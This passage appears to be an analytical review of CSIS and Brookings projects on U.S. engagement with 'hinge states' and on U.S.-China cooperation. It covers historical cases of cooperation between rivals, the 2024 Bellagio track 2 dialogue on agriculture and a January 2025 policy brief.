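*Fulcrums of Order* (December 2, 2025), edited by Alterman and McElwee, applies this interest to countries that China and the United States are both courting. It covers eight "hinge states": Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. All are regional powers that want close ties with Washington as well as Beijing and Moscow. The editors ask how the United States should deal with these countries and how their choices will affect international rules and institutions.

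Alterman alone signed CSIS's *Executive Summary*, which gives the main argument. Wealthy countries produce a much smaller share of the world's output than they did 40 years ago, and former colonies have become powers themselves. China and Russia encourage these countries to see themselves as a "Global South" opposed to the West. Alterman thinks many of these countries' complaints are legitimate, and that the United States should address them instead of defending the status quo.

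Alterman recommends small partnerships on particular problems, with results that people in the hinge states can see. Washington should help with these states' own priorities, such as health, technology and the damage from climate change, and support reforms that give them more say in international institutions. It should also make the rewards for cooperation and the consequences of harmful behaviour clearer. He thinks the label "major non-NATO ally" now describes America's past friendships better than its future ones.

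This advice is in some tension with Alterman's fear of a world of short-term bargains in which common rules wear away, because partnerships on single issues can easily turn into such bargains. His main example is the agreement to end the fighting in Gaza, for which the Trump administration sought the backing of eight Muslim-majority countries, including four of the hinge states. They had their own reasons to help, and the effort succeeded. That shows Washington can win these governments over on an issue they care about, but it is not much evidence that they would defend international rules when doing so went against their own interests.

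## What did the CSIS-Brookings project conclude about U.S.-China cooperation?

In November 2022, the Freeman Chair and the Brookings Institution's John L. Thornton China Center began a joint project on how Americans and Chinese could still work together on problems such as epidemics, hunger and climate change. The Gates and Hewlett foundations paid for it. At the public launch on June 6, 2023, Ryan Hass named himself, Patricia Kim, Blanchette and McElwee as the project's leaders, according to the Brookings transcript, *Is There Room for US-China Collaboration in an Era of Strategic Competition?* (2023).

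The organisers assumed that U.S.-China relations would stay bad. CSIS's *Advancing Collaboration in an Era of Strategic Competition* explains that they wanted a "playbook" of methods for cooperating anyway, including methods for people outside government such as scientists and charities. The Center for a New American Security had argued in *Getting real about US–China cooperation* (2021) that few people had analysed the practice of cooperation rigorously, and that the usual American reasons for it weren't producing results.

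Even cooperation on health had become difficult. Steve Davis, who chaired the project's advisory council, wrote in CSIS's *Finding Safe Harbors for Development Impact* that health work was a "safe harbor" from politics until the two countries fell out over the origins of Covid-19.

### Four cases of rivals working together

The organisers commissioned four histories. In CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, the health analyst Nellie Bristol describes how the Soviet Union proposed eradicating the disease in 1958, soon after it rejoined the World Health Organization (WHO). Moscow wanted to challenge American influence in the WHO and to stop the hundreds of cases that reached the Soviet Union each year from India and Pakistan. Washington did little at first, but by the mid-1960s the Vietnam War was hurting its reputation and its own campaign against malaria was failing. From 1967 it led an intensified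 smallpox programme, with the Soviet Union supplying most of the vaccine, and the last case occurred in 1977.

The United States spent $32 million on the worldwide campaign, about as much as it spent every two years on controlling smallpox at home. Bristol gives most of the credit to the WHO, where the American and Soviet governments could each take part without working for the other. She also thinks it helped that politicians mostly left the experts alone. When some Soviet vaccine turned out to be ineffective, for example, the programme's American director settled the matter quietly with his Soviet counterparts.

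In *Cooperation amidst Great Power Rivalry*, the historian Melvyn Leffler calls cooperation an indispensable element of national security policy. In the abridged Chinese translation that Peking University published, *大国竞争中的合作* (2023), he argues that every Cold War president from Truman to Reagan saw some cooperation with Moscow as useful to American security. They also avoided challenging the Soviet Union in places it considered vital, and the Soviets didn't cross American red lines again after the Cuban missile crisis.

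The other two histories are about China itself. Bouey's *U.S.-China Collaboration on HIV/AIDS* covers 2002 to 2018. The SARS epidemic had exposed gaps in China's health system, which made Beijing more open to American help. In return, U.S. researchers got data they would have struggled to collect at home. American doctors also persuaded Chinese officials to offer services to sex workers and gay people. The partnership has since weakened, according to the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *A Look Back at U.S.-China Cooperation on HIV* (2024).

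In *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy*, Smith recalls leading the White House team on the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. She showed China's ambassador a graph of projected cases and told him that only two countries were big enough to bend the curve. That November he brought her a photograph of American soldiers unloading mobile laboratories from Chinese planes. Smith also acknowledges that China gave far less than the United States did and that the two militaries didn't coordinate on the ground. Hass, one of the project's leaders, had a part in this success. As the White House's China director at the time, he suggested the meeting with the ambassador and went to it with Smith.

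### The meeting in Bellagio

The organisers also held workshops with Chinese and American experts, then tested their ideas in a track 2 dialogue. Because such a dialogue is unofficial, participants can explain the reasons behind a government's position, which officials seldom do in formal talks, and make proposals that neither government has endorsed.

Track 2 dialogues have become harder to hold. Many Chinese participants fear questioning at the U.S. border, and many Americans became warier of travelling to China after it detained two Canadians from 2018 to 2021. Chinese experts also risk their careers if they propose a new idea that seems to depart from the party line.

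The project held its own four-day dialogue in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. It covered climate-smart agriculture, meaning farming that produces more food, emits less greenhouse gas and copes better with a changing climate. McElwee had been working on related questions, and on March 15 CSIS published a brief on China's food security that she wrote with five colleagues.

The organisers chose agriculture because it was promising but not easy. Biden had raised food security with Xi in 2022, and a joint agriculture committee met in January 2024 for the first time since 2015. But Congress was worried about Chinese purchases of American farmland, and Beijing wanted to depend less on American food. Agriculture was therefore a fair, moderately difficult test. It was much easier than advanced chips or Taiwan, since senior officials on both sides had already spoken in favour of cooperation.

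McElwee described the project's method at a Brookings event on December 6, 2024, recorded in Brookings' *Where Are US-China Relations Headed?* (2024). The group began with the political limits in Washington and Beijing, put them aside while the experts exchanged ideas, and came back to them at the end. The organisers picked three topics in advance, including food security in third countries and the limits of technology sharing, but they dropped the agenda when the conversation turned to more useful subjects.

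In CSIS's *The Case for U.S.-China Cooperation on Climate-Smart Agriculture* (May 7, 2024), McElwee and four co-authors reported that the experts agreed the two countries should work together on farming in dry regions, food waste and common ways to measure agriculture's effect on the climate. The experts also wanted better public data on food markets. They were less sure about alternative proteins, because American companies might lose intellectual property in China. The organisers reported plenty of enthusiasm but no joint programme to carry this out.

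### The January 2025 brief

Hass, McElwee and Ryan McElveen of Brookings compiled the lessons in *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, which CSIS published on January 15, 2025. McElwee was by then running PCFR in Phoenix, although the programme for the December event still listed her as a CSIS fellow.

The authors observe that the political climate strongly affects what people outside government can do together. In tense periods, they write, the safest and most effective projects are those that clearly serve both countries' national interests. They also say that track 2 meetings need a new format.

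They also make four recommendations:

- Treat coordination as a normal part of competition.
- Have leaders set priorities and use their summits to get results.
- Find venues that both governments can accept.
- Use track 2 dialogues to spot opportunities and get around obstacles.

Their main example of leadership from the top is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Many of the chemicals used to make it came from China. In October 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer led a bipartisan delegation to Beijing and asked Xi to act. A month later, Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco to improve cooperation between their law enforcement agencies. They reviewed the results when they met again in Lima in November 2024. The authors argue that the second summit mattered because no leader wants to arrive having broken a promise.

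American overdose deaths fell over this period, and the authors say the process saved lives. It may have, but they give no figures for shipments of the chemicals, and deaths can fall for other reasons, such as better treatment or changes in the drug market. The sequence of meetings better supports a smaller claim, that a summit can get two reluctant bureaucracies to talk.

The example also fits poorly with the project's original purpose. Presidents and police dealt with fentanyl, whereas the project was meant to help scientists, charities and companies. In May 2024, McElwee and her co-authors had written that many of the Bellagio ideas might depend on such people cooperating "despite, not because of," their governments. Eight months later, she and her co-authors on the brief thought cooperation was unlikely to grow from the bottom up and that leaders would probably have to make room for it.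 The histories support the later view. Even in the smallpox campaign, the experts had their freedom only after both governments had decided to take part.

Because neither government likes to support a programme the other leads, the authors suggest working through the United Nations or giving separately to the same cause. During the pandemic, Washington and Beijing couldn't work together on a vaccine, but both gave substantial sums to Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. This kind of cooperation probably survived when more ambitious forms didn't because neither side had to trust the other or agree on a plan.

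The authors want longer track 2 meetings with more free time, because breakthroughs often happen on walks or over meals. They want both sides to help write the agenda, and interpreters to translate simultaneously so that the conversation doesn't turn into a series of speeches. Moderators should cut off anyone who attacks the other country's leaders. Above all, they want participants to pass on what they learn to their governments, so that the talks don't become "salons for admiring problems."

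The Bellagio meeting was partly a test of whether a neutral country makes a better venue. One meeting couldn't settle the question, because the organisers had no similar meeting in China or the United States to compare it with. Most of the experts they consulted thought people spoke more openly in places like Italy or Singapore. But neither place is equally easy for both sides to reach, since Chinese visitors need a visa for Italy and Americans don't, while Singapore is much closer to China.

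The brief contains no proposal on artificial intelligence, although McElwee had mentioned it at the project's launch in June 2023 as an example of how cooperation can serve national security. She said the United States could make its own decisions about autonomous weapons that use AI, but couldn't rule out a catastrophe without China's cooperation.

### Would cooperation weaken the United States?

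Hass, McElveen and McElwee acknowledge two objections common in Washington. Some analysts think that asking for China's help gives Beijing leverage to demand that the United States ease pressure on other issues in return. Others fear that Washington would value the cooperation so much that it would hold back on Taiwan or export controls.

The project concluded that the United States and China can work together on a particular problem and still compete. It proposed that the United States cooperate only where that would make Americans safer, healthier or richer, rather than for the sake of better relations, and that China bear part of the cost.

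This is a sensible rule for American policy, but Beijing doesn't have to follow it. Blanchette noted at Brookings in 2023 that China had cut off several channels with Washington the year before, including on climate. Michael Mazarr of RAND, on the same panel, doubted that small successes would lead to larger ones. He thought China's leaders wanted the big disputes settled first. Leffler's history raises another difficulty. If American restraint in places Moscow considered vital helped keep the Cold War stable, cooperation with China might also require some restraint, and Beijing would want it most over Taiwan.

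On the panel, McElwee argued that the United States should make use of the rivalry. China wants influence in poorer countries, so the United States should publicly invite it to join projects there. If China refused, or joined and didn't deliver, those countries would notice. Her smallpox example is a good precedent, since the Soviet proposal came partly from envy of American influence. Her other example was the war in Ukraine. She hoped that China's need for good relations with Europe would push it towards a constructive role, but China went on to help Russia rebuild its arms industry, as Shirk pointed out a year later.

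### How good is the evidence?

All four histories describe cooperation that happened. They show how rivals managed it, but they can't show which conditions made it possible, because the same conditions may have been present in cases where cooperation failed. Bristol does discuss failed campaigns against other diseases, but the campaign against malaria, her main example, failed largely because mosquitoes spread the disease.

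Covid-19 would have been a good fifth case. Both countries badly needed to stop the virus, and they had the WHO as a venue and decades of joint work behind them. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reminded the launch audience that American experts had helped build China's disease control agency. In her view, domestic politics still kept China's government from cooperating as it should have. So a shared interest, an international venue, and a history of working together aren't enough to ensure cooperation.

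Smith mentions in passing that cooperation between Washington and Beijing had already declined by the time Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. Because the disease was the same but relations were worse, the comparison with 2014 supports the project's observation about the political climate, although China also had large investments and thousands of workers to protect in West Africa in 2014.

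The Bellagio meeting was the project's only live trial, and its participants were unusually well suited to it. Many already knew each other, several of the Americans had studied or worked in China, and several of the Chinese had degrees from American universities. The discussions may therefore have gone well more because of who was invited than because of the walks or the length of the meeting. Such people will also become harder to find, because fewer students now go from either country to the other, as Caitlin Welsh, who runs the CSIS food security programme, told the December audience at Brookings.

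No serving politicians took part. Professor Lieberthal, who had attended with the Brookings group, called this the "missing link" at the same event. He said experts from the two countries usually end up agreeing, but they need to learn what politicians will accept, and politicians need to learn which projects are safe. McElwee agreed that the idea of cooperation had met resistance, particularly over technology transfer. She said the next phase would include separate sessions with sceptics, including serving policymakers from both countries, to hear their objections before the experts settled on proposals.
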